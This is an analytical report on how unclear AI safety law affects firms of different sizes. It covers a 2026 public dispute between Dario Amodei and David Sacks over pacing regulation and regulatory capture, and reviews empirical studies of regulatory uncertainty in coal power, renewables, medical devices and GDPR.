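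This small firm would ignore a clear rule too, because losing $60 million is cheaper than spending $100 million. Vagueness does not change what it does, so only the large company pays more because the standard is vague. A firm with between $100 million and about $168 million at risk would obey the clear rule but spend nothing under the vague one, so vagueness undermines safety at these firms.

The small firm in this example is in a bad position, with a 99% chance of losing everything it has. The result assumes that the firm pays for precautions with money the regulator could not have taken. If precautions and penalties both come out of the same $60 million, the firm does better to spend about $40 million on precautions, because the regulator cannot seize money the firm has already spent. Even then, it has only about a 7% chance of meeting the standard.

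Having few assets protects a company more when punishment is unlikely, as when it pays only after a rare accident. But a firm that cannot pay damages may still fear losing its customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that market pressure already encourages care when a product harms the people who buy it, but does much less when it harms others. A start-up selling software to hospitals therefore has a commercial reason to avoid harming patients, even if it has few assets, but less reason to worry that a criminal will use its model against someone else. Even the richest developer would be unable to pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

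Some start-ups go further and build their business on unsettled law. In their 2017 article *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry define the term as pursuing a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their examples include Uber and Airbnb. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow too big to ban, and mobilise their users politically.

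This gamble is more attractive to a company with few assets. For example, an AI service might cost $10 million to launch and earn $200 million if the law turns out to allow it, but leave its provider owing $400 million if the law turns out to forbid it. A start-up with nothing except the $10 million can lose only that, so launching is worthwhile on average if the chance that the law allows the service is above 5%. An incumbent that would have to pay the full $400 million needs that chance to be above 68%. If uncertainty keeps the incumbent out, the start-up has time to establish itself.

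Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits start-ups that are well funded, well connected, easy to expand and popular with the public, especially when they challenge state or local laws and fight in politics instead of in court. An app that gives legal or medical advice might fit that description, but a company secretly training a dangerous model would not, because it could hardly ask people to defend a model they had never used.

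### Which rivals the arguments apply to

A frontier leader such as Anthropic competes most immediately with other well-funded laboratories. Differences in legal fees hardly matter between them, none qualifies for a small-firm exemption, and all have plenty to lose from an ordinary fine. Diversification may matter more. Gryc (2026) argues in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* that the industry's economics favour companies that own their infrastructure, and that Anthropic's reliance on models leaves it exposed. By that reasoning, Google could bear a long legal delay more easily than Anthropic could.

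Official discretion could matter even more. If an agency blocks one laboratory's model and lets a rival release a similar one, the rival gains customers for as long as the block lasts, even if both companies spent the same amount on safety and legal advice. The same uncertain law can therefore affect two equally rich firms very differently, and neither can count on being the one that benefits.

A developer just below a legal threshold escapes the main duties but may still build very capable models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the computing threshold that California legislators proposed that year.

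A developer near a computing-power threshold may not know whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing power used for training should include failed runs or the power used to generate artificial training data. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and a developer uses 90 to train its model and 20 more to generate the data. The law applies only if those 20 units count, and the rule could differ from state to state. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may adjust their methods to stay just below the threshold, and that regulators may respond by auditing training practices, at considerable expense to everyone.

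The fixed-cost argument applies most strongly to a developer that is about to cross the threshold. It would take on the same duties as the largest firms while its revenue was still modest, so it might choose to stay small. That would protect the leading firm from one of the rivals most likely to catch up with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate companies according to something like their total annual spending on AI research and development. A firm just below a spending threshold would still have a reason to stay there, but it would probably find it easier to tell whether the rules applied to it. A very capable small model from a large company would also no longer escape regulation.

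A start-up that builds on other companies' models often buys from the leading developer and also competes with it, for example in coding tools. The arguments about judgment-proof firms and regulatory entrepreneurship apply best to this kind of start-up, because it can launch cheaply and has little to lose. Frontier safety duties mostly fall on the model's developer, so legal costs seriously disadvantage the start-up only if lawmakers extend those duties to customised models.

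A company that builds its product on another developer's model is still affected by that developer's regulatory uncertainty, since the developer may delay or withdraw the model. The company can protect itself by making its product work with several models, or by running an open-weight model on its own servers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that customers were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model, which gives some reason to think that switching is practical.

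### The dispute over regulatory capture

In autumn 2026, these arguments entered a public dispute over regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it covers at the public's expense. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, cooperation between governments and industry on the pace of development, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

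David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to any approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

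In October, Sacks discussed a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Because computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that only a few large companies cross today may cover much smaller ones later. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

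On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control of the overall pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes how these would work. Developers would have to assess every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, because a model can cause trouble before release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do inside banks. The government could block a release or even a training run, and an agency could stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

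Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could get longer over time.

The plan would reduce some uncertainties and create others. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, which would make official discretion more predictable, but someone would still have to decide which safeguards match a given capability. According to Parekh, Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A developer could therefore satisfy the federal agency and still face a stricter state law or a claim for damages. Each additional state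 law would also add legal fees, which are harder on small developers if the law covers them.

Sacks replied that the plan was obvious regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his central claim: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that big laboratories sell a single family of models, while other businesses produce many small custom ones. This is his best argument, because it shows that a firm's costs can depend on how many models it makes as well as how much it sells. If assessing each model cost $2 million, a laboratory with five models a year would pay $10 million, and a much smaller company with 50 customised models would pay $100 million.

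Sacks's argument about cost works only if the law covers small models, and Amodei's plan is about frontier models. VandeHei and Allen mention the usual response, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and customise them with few guardrails. That may be a good reason to regulate small models, but it does not answer Sacks's complaint, because regulating them would extend the duties to the firms he says cannot afford them.

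Amodei's best argument is that no company can make its rivals slow down. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Sacks's alternative, voluntary restraint, looks weak on this point. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Sacks opposes exempting them. Each company would then have to slow down alone, and could lose much of the market to rivals that don't.

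Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, argues more generally that licensing need not lead to regulatory capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But an industry can thrive while few newcomers enter it, so its success doesn't show whether the rules protect incumbents.

Much of the dispute is about why Anthropic wants regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when it first called for a slowdown. In a newsletter post the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the big American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were reducing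 their commercial advantage.

Some of Anthropic's conduct suggests a motive other than protecting incumbents. VandeHei and Allen report that it postponed model releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A plan designed purely to protect incumbents would also probably have shielded them from lawsuits and overridden stricter state laws. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the plan would help the company, though one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of that.

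A rule's effect depends on its details, not on a firm's motive for supporting it. Whether Anthropic supported a law out of sincere fear or for profit, the law could keep start-ups out of the market or prevent a disaster. Shortly before Amodei's second essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant in practice, so opponents attacked things its supporters did not want and supporters promised benefits it would not bring.

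In July 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba launched the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which Gryc describes as allegedly close in performance to Anthropic's Fable 5. If American law slowed only American laboratories, these competitors would gain on them. A Chinese developer four months behind would catch up after two 60-day waits if each wait delayed the leader's next model by the full 60 days. Anthropic would then be asking for a law that hurt its own market position.

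If American law also barred customers from using models that no approved tester had assessed, the open-weight alternatives would become more expensive or leave the market, and the leading laboratories could charge more. This outcome would fit Salop and Scheffman's theory well. The rule would also affect American companies such as Meta, which released the weights of a large model in October 2026.

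The export controls that Amodei wants to keep fit the theory better than his safety proposals do, because they make advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to obtain and directly cost Anthropic little. He says he wants to stay ahead of China because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The controls could serve that purpose and also protect Anthropic's prices, even if everyone knew exactly what the law required.

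## Statistical studies of uncertainty in other industries

Economists have used data from other industries to check whether companies change their plans when policy is uncertain. Some studies cover American business as a whole, and others follow power stations, wind farms or medical devices while a particular rule was unclear or under threat. The main difficulty in all of them is separating the effects of uncertainty from the effects of bad economic news and the burden of the rule itself.

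### A newspaper index of policy uncertainty

Nobody can observe uncertainty directly, so Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, counted newspaper articles. For each month from 1985, they searched ten leading American newspapers for articles containing "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one of six policy terms such as "Congress", "deficit" or "regulation". They divided each newspaper's count by its total number of articles that month, put the results on a common scale, and averaged them across newspapers into an index with a mean of 100 for 1985 to 2009.

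Trained students checked the automated index by reading 12,000 articles and judging whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index based on their judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated one in quarterly data. The automated index rises sharply around wars, close presidential elections and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling. But "regulation" is only one of the six policy terms, so a high reading may have nothing to do with regulation. The index also misses ambiguity in an existing rule unless newspapers write about it.

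Baker and colleagues then compared firms that depend heavily on government purchases with firms that do not. When policy uncertainty rose, the dependent firms cut investment and slowed hiring more than the others did. This comparison removes effects that all firms share equally, such as the general effect of a recession, but it gives little idea of the total effect on the economy. To estimate the total effect, they used a statistical model of how the index and the economy move together over time. A rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded falls of about 6% in investment and 0.35% in employment. They warned that these results do not necessarily show cause and effect, because policy also responds to the economy.

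*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016), the best-known application of the index, found that companies invest less when the index is high. The sample was 10,278 American companies with quarterly accounts from 1987 to 2013, according to *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016). When the index doubled, investment rates were about 8.7% lower on average, so a company that would otherwise have invested $100 million in a quarter invested about $91 million. *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (Purdue University, 2017) adds that the effect grew for four or five quarters and could last for eight, after which companies caught up on investments they had put off.

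Gulen and Ion found a significantly stronger link among firms whose investments are hard to reverse and among firms that depend on government spending. The option value of waiting would predict the first result. By the same reasoning, frontier developers would be among the more sensitive firms because they have data centres and long contracts for computing power.

However, the 8.7% figure may reflect a weak economy rather than uncertainty. Every company in the sample faced the same index at the same time, and the index tends to be high when the economy is weak and companies would invest less anyway. *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty* (Akey, Julio and Liu, 2023) split this index and other text-based measures into the part that could be predicted from past wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP, and the part that could not. Past economic conditions explained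 more than half of the variation in most of the measures.

Akey and colleagues reproduced the finding that investment falls when the index rises, but the predictable part of the index accounted for the entire link. The rest of the index still reflected shocks such as the September 2001 attacks and the debt-ceiling dispute, but had no effect on investment in most of their tests. They do not conclude that uncertainty is harmless, because recessions may bring real uncertainty that their method cannot separate from the recession itself.

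Firms with irreversible investments react more strongly, but this does not prove that uncertainty is the cause either, because a firm that cannot sell unwanted equipment may also suffer more in a recession. The comparison between firms that do and do not sell to the government is stronger evidence, but even there a firm may be reacting to expected budget cuts rather than uncertainty. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 8.7% to an AI company facing an unclear safety law. In *Unpacking Policy Uncertainty*, Hlatshwayo (2016) criticizes most of this literature for treating policy uncertainty as a single thing. Studies of particular rules avoid that problem.

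### Coal plants waiting for a court

In 2005, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule to reduce pollution from power plants in 28 eastern states. From 2010, coal plants there would have to surrender two permits, instead of one, for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, asked a court to exempt them. Their plants had to wait until December 2008 for a final ruling, which exempted Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas under the rule.

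*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) used this lawsuit to compare 81 coal-burning units in the three states with 880 in the other states under the rule and 200 in states outside it. A plant could install a scrubber, an expensive device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases, or make a much smaller commitment by buying permits or cleaner coal. Between 2004 and 2009, average emissions fell by 0.33 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in the other states under the rule, but only 0.08 pounds in the three states that had gone to court. After allowing for differences between plants, Dorsey found little evidence that plants waiting for the court had cut their emissions more than plants the rule never covered.

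The published version of Dorsey's *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) estimates that plants less likely to face the rule reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and that uncertainty raised compliance costs by $124 million because it delayed efficient investments. This report counts the $124 million as an uncertainty cost. However, the figure is fragile, since Dorsey put it at $386 million in a January 2017 draft and at $252 million three months later.

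When Dorsey looked only at companies that ran plants both in the three states and in other states, he still found that emissions fell less where the rule was in doubt. The estimated gap was about twice as large as in the full sample, though much less precise. Since the same companies behaved differently in different states, a lack of money is unlikely to explain the gap.

The study has two main weaknesses. Other lawsuits threatened the rule in every state, and Dorsey has to assume that they affected all the plants equally. The lawsuit by the three states also made their plants less likely to face the rule, in addition to creating uncertainty. Suppose a scrubber costs $60 million and saves a plant $100 million if the rule applies, but nothing if it does not. A plant that is certain to face the rule should buy it. A plant with a 50% chance of facing the rule expects to save only $50 million,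 so it should not buy the scrubber even if it gains nothing by waiting. Plants in Florida and Texas did install more scrubbers after those states lost in court, but they would have done so whether uncertainty or the lower chance of facing the rule had been holding them back.

A scrubber protects the public from a company's pollution, so it is closer to an AI safeguard than to a data centre. Under either explanation, an AI developer that expects a court or legislature to strike down a safety law might similarly put off the expensive safeguards the law requires, while releasing products on schedule. The effect could be smaller in AI, because developers have their own reasons to prevent some accidents and many safeguards are easier to change than a scrubber.

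### Renewable power and the risk of repeal

Many American states have a renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to buy a set share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. An investor who builds a wind farm to meet this demand may lose money if the state repeals the standard. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied whether this risk made the standards less effective. She could not observe how likely investors thought a repeal was, so she used a state's record of reversing earlier electricity policy as a sign of instability.

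The standards increased investment in renewable power on average, but by significantly less in states with a history of reversals. Fabrizio told The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, that she had expected less investment in the uncertain states but found that the standards had no significant effect there. As with the coal plants, uncertainty about a rule mainly reduced the rule's effect. But a state that abandoned one electricity reform may also have had weaker enforcement or a recent power crisis, and either could also explain the weaker effect by discouraging investors.

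Holburn's (2012) comparison of Ontario and Texas suggests that how easily officials can change a policy matters more to investors than whether politicians attack it. In Ontario, ministers set renewable energy targets by directive, and after 2003 successive ministers repeatedly changed the direction and pace of policy. Texas wrote its standard into legislation, which survived more than 25 bills to change or repeal it. In surveys, renewable energy firms identified unstable policy as a major reason why investment in Ontario fell short. Two cases cannot prove much, since Ontario and Texas differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason for caution about proposals to give AI regulators a lot of flexibility.

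### Companies that invest anyway

German power companies faced great uncertainty when the EU introduced emissions trading, and officials' decisions resolved much of it in sudden steps. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009), a case study covering 80% of the German power generation industry, nevertheless found that companies do not necessarily postpone investment in such conditions.

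Hoffmann and colleagues trace the decisions to invest to three motives. Companies wanted to secure resources that would help them compete, as a power company might by taking a good site before a rival does. They also wanted to get more out of complementary resources, which could include an existing grid connection or experienced staff. And they wanted to relieve institutional pressure, for instance from a government demanding new capacity.

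A case study like this can explain why companies invested, but not how much more they would have invested under clear rules. Competition helps reconcile it with the coal-plant results. Companies have a reason to build power stations early when they face competitors, as in Grenadier's model of investment races, but a plant gains little by installing a scrubber before its rivals do.

All three motives probably apply to frontier developers. They compete for chips, electricity and researchers, they can use new computing power in existing products, and they face pressure from governments that want a domestic AI industry. They are therefore likely to keep building data centres when the law is uncertain. If they postpone anything, it is more likely to be spending that brings no competitive advantage, which could include spending on some safeguards.

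### The first medical device of its kind

Manufacturers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk medical devices in the United States. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device in a new category spent 34% longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern roughly estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The first-in-category devices in the study date from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

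Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' summary of a talk by Stern, attributes the delay mainly to confusion about evidence. Officials were unsure how to assess the results of different kinds of studies, and companies were unsure what data to collect. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

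The first companies in a new drug market do not suffer this penalty and may even have an advantage. Stern's explanation, reported in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs are relatively similar to one another and officials have decades of experience regulating them.

Nine types of device is a small sample, and the FDA did not choose them at random. It may publish guidance once it has learned enough from early applications, in which case later approvals would have become faster even without it. The data consist of the FDA's premarket approvals, as Stern explained in a discussion on a video site for IGERT, an American research training programme. They leave out any device that a company abandoned because it could not tell what evidence the FDA wanted, so the study may understate the harm.

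Companies with little money were less likely to be first to market with a new type of device. Their share among pioneers was 25% to 52% lower than among later entrants, according to Smith School of Business. Stern considers this consistent with delay being more costly for firms that struggle to raise money, though small firms may also go first less often because inventing a new type of device is expensive. If Stern is right, better-funded companies could stay solvent and keep entering new markets despite the uncertainty, but they still launched their products seven months late.

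Large companies can also be too cautious to enter a market. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, participants described the lack of clear regulation as a major impediment for large pharmaceutical and device companies, which were used to strict approval processes and had a "caution first" culture. One project manager blamed the company's own legal and compliance departments. The interviews do not show how common this is, but these companies were not held back by a shortage of money.

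### How far the device results apply to AI

A frontier developer is often like the maker of the first device in a category. When its model gains a new and possibly dangerous ability, regulators have no earlier case to compare it with, and the developer becomes the test case for its rivals.

The main difference is that a medical device needs approval before sale. If the FDA is confused about the evidence, the device stays off the market even if its maker is confident. An AI developer under a broad duty to keep risks acceptable, with no approval step, can release its model and defend the decision later, delay the release, or take extra precautions. Stern's figures don't show which it would choose. The figures would be much more relevant if developers had to submit a safety case and wait for an answer, as they might under the regime that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

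With such an approval step, a seven-month delay could do more damage in AI than in medicine. Seven months is 16% to 21% of the time that the maker of a pioneering medical device expects to have the market to itself, which implies roughly three to four years. Frontier AI models have much shorter leads, so a rival that did not have to wait could release a comparable model first.

However, AI regulators might learn faster than the FDA did, because each frontier model release raises many of the same questions, while medical devices vary widely.

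### Whether uncertainty does more harm than regulation

In April 2026, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published a commentary titled *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. In it, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) argue that uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". They were responding to an executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, and they think the order may itself create uncertainty.

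To support this ranking, a study would have to measure both effects in the same setting, and most of the research that Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe does not appear to do so. They use studies of European privacy law as evidence about regulation, but they also suggest that one apparent effect of the law, a shift from radical to incremental innovation, may partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply. One of their examples of harmful uncertainty concerns monetary policy rather than product regulation. They also report that uncertainty slows the development of nanomedicine, but they don't compare this with the effect of clear rules.

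Stern's study comes closest to separating the effect of uncertainty from that of regulation itself. The first device and the later ones needed the same kind of approval, so the approval requirement can't explain why the first took longer. The results on guidance suggest that unclear requirements explain much of the extra delay. The study doesn't show that uncertainty is the larger problem, though, because later devices still spent about 21 months in the approval process, three times as long as the extra delay for being first. Some of those 21 months may also have been due to unclear requirements, and some of the scrutiny presumably protected patients.

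Other research on medical devices suggests that regulation itself can hold back innovation considerably. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that deregulation increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, with no increase in severe adverse events. But removing a requirement also removes any uncertainty about how to meet it, which may explain part of these gains.

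A delay can discourage innovation even when companies know exactly how long it will last. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on EU device regulation, describes an economic model in which time spent on assessment uses up a device's patent term. The model estimates that adding three years of protection for the highest-risk devices would increase development work aimed at the EU by about 13%. Regulation causes this loss of innovation through delay, so clearer rules would reduce it only if they also made assessment faster.

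Dorsey's study does compare a fairly firm rule, a doubtful rule and no rule, but it measures pollution control rather than innovation. Plants under the firmer rule cut pollution the most, while plants under the doubtful rule behaved much like plants with no rule. In this case uncertainty did harm by removing most of the regulation's effect, so it makes little sense to ask whether the uncertainty or the regulation was worse.

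Studies therefore agree more often about the direction of uncertainty's effects than about the direction of regulation's, which is a weaker claim than the one in the commentary. This agreement doesn't show how large the effects are. Regulation's effects could be mixed because it does a lot of harm in some industries and a lot of good in others, while uncertainty does a little harm in most. The agreement is also less solid than it looks, given what Akey and colleagues found about the newspaper index and the German companies that invested anyway.

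Vinals Musquera and Brennen also conclude that large firms cope better than small ones, because they can more easily absorb costs, delay investment and adapt with the help of their own lawyers. Delaying investment may well help a large firm survive, but it is still a change to the firm's plans.

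## Studies of European privacy law and firm size

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual precedent in arguments about who can bear the costs of unclear technology law. The EU passed it in 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Much of the law consists of broad principles. For example, companies must take "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect personal data, but the law does not list the measures. Guidance on some basic questions arrived only after enforcement had begun. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Because the law covers firms of every size, researchers can compare its effects on large and small companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of firms covered at more than 20 million and lists fines ranging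 from €75 for a restaurant to €1.2 billion for Meta.

The GDPR removed some uncertainty too. It replaced a 1995 directive that each country had implemented differently. This change probably helped companies operating in many countries more than those operating in one. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the combined effect of new costs, unclear duties and greater uniformity.

### What the law cost companies

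One research project produced two very different estimates of lost profits. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper covering 61 countries, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) estimated that the law reduced exposed companies' profits by 8% and their sales by 2% on average. Amazon repeats these figures on its European website. But in the version published under the same title in the journal *Economic Inquiry*, Frey and Presidente (2024) found that profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms, with no effect on their sales. Across all the firms in the sample, they found no statistically significant effect on profits or sales.

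Both versions compare firms before and after 2018 according to how much their industry, in their country, sold to the EU in 2010. The working paper counted all sales and included European companies. The published version counted only sales to consumers, whose data the law protects. It also left out European companies, because other economic troubles in Europe would have hurt them too, and allowed each industry to follow its own trend. These changes reduced the sample to 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries. The published design is better, so 2.1% is the figure to use. That figure compares technology firms one standard deviation apart in their exposure to European consumers, so it describes heavily exposed firms, not the average one. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the GDPR necessarily caused the fall.

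The loss also seems to have been temporary. Profits began to fall in 2017, while companies were preparing for the law, and the effect was no longer statistically significant from 2019. One-off expenses rose by about 23%, but ordinary operating expenses barely changed. But the data for 2019 are limited and there are almost none for 2020, so it is hard to be sure that profits recovered.

Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies that used only European data centres with similar companies that used only American ones, about 37,000 in all. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with the American ones. The law was meant to limit how much personal data companies hold, so part of the fall in storage is a sign that it worked.

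Demirer and colleagues estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive on average, and 28% more expensive for software companies, to make companies cut back this much. Software companies spend more on computing than on storing data, so their combined cost of the two rose by only 5.3%. Data and computing make up about 12% of software companies' costs, so their total production costs rose by about 0.6%. The increase was 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all these industries, the added cost comes to about €18 billion a year.

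The most dramatic results concern mobile apps. The law required developers to ask permission before using customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let customers see, correct and erase it (NBER, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*). Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the market, the law reduces app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

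Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study lacked a control condition and a key variable, and so probably overestimated the exits. This objection is serious because, without a comparison group of apps that the law did not affect, other changes in the store around May 2018 can look like effects of the GDPR.

### Whether large companies gained

Chen and colleagues found that profits at technology firms with fewer than 500 employees fell by almost twice the average for all firms, while the effect on large technology firms was not statistically significant. Tech Monitor reported the estimated falls as about 12% for the smaller technology firms and 4.6% for the large ones. Large technology firms may have lost a good deal, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. These figures suggest only that large technology firms lost less than smaller ones, although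 Frey told Tech Monitor that the law had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones.

The published results on size are weaker. When Frey and Presidente ranked firms by sales, small firms did no worse than large ones, but when they ranked them by number of employees, small firms did about two percentage points worse. When they used assets, only the small firms' loss was statistically significant. Frey and Presidente advise caution because their database contains too few small firms.

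Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of companies, and even the largest fifth faced a 14% increase. Their estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data a company holds, so this gap is in addition to any disadvantage small firms have in paying fixed legal bills. The comparison leaves out multinational companies, including the technology giants.

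Evidence on those giants comes from *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), which covers the suppliers that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers when it opens a web page, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. A week after enforcement began, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

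The remaining business was more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, which runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Google's share of all connections between websites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%.

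Both companies nevertheless lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% to 72%, and the share using Facebook fell from 50% to 45%. Together, the figures imply that Google lost about 5% of its connections, Facebook about 10%, and all other suppliers combined about 19%, so Google and Facebook both grew relative to the rest of the market.

They may have gained revenue. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018, but that comparison does not show how fast their revenue would have grown without the GDPR.

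Not all large suppliers benefited. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, 99% kept Google's. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large suppliers to comply better with the law, or may have preferred their products. Visitors' choices about consent do not seem to explain the overall rise in concentration, because it was about the same on sites with and without privacy tools.

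By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to about where they started. The exception was advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was 6% more concentrated.

The largest companies also became the test cases. France's data protection authority imposed the first GDPR penalties for unlawful cookie practices on Google (€100 million) and Amazon (€35 million) in December 2020. It fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000 the following July.

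### The burden of the law and its lack of clarity

None of these studies separates the cost of obeying the GDPR from the cost of not knowing what it required. The temporary fall in profits that Frey and Presidente found could reflect the compliance cost of setting up new systems. It could also reflect uncertainty, because legal advice on an unclear law is a one-off expense too, and companies become less uncertain as they learn how regulators behave. An app may also disappear either because its developer cannot afford to comply or because they cannot work out what the law requires.

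Demirer and colleagues say that their production cost figures leave out fixed compliance costs and regulatory uncertainty. But they also say that the estimated rise in the cost of data can be read as the cost each company perceives, which depends on what it believes about enforcement and how much it dislikes risk. If a company deletes useful records because it is unsure whether it may keep them, the estimate goes up. The 22% estimate therefore includes the effect of some excessive caution, but not lawyers' fees or delayed products.

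The website data are more informative because they show when companies acted. Companies had known the text of the law for two years, yet about three quarters of the cut in suppliers came within a few days of the deadline. Websites began adding suppliers again within weeks, and EU regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Companies may have been too cautious at first and relaxed when no fines followed. Johnson and colleagues think weak enforcement may have contributed to the rebound.

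Other facts fit this explanation less well. By the end of the year, websites had restored only a third of the connections they had broken, so most of the rebound was new connections. The use of outside suppliers had also been growing by about 6% a year before the law, and if that growth continued, it would account for about a fifth of the rebound.

Websites were cautious only in some respects. Many loaded tracking cookies before visitors had agreed to them, and most of those that asked for consent made it easier to accept than to refuse. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry's practices. Because no fines had shown where the limits were, websites decided for themselves what compliance meant.

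### Differences between regulators

Comparing similar companies under the same law, some with clear guidance and some without, would be a good way to isolate the effect of uncertainty. The GDPR comes close to allowing this because each country has its own regulator, and the regulators differ a great deal. In one survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough money, staff or technical resources.

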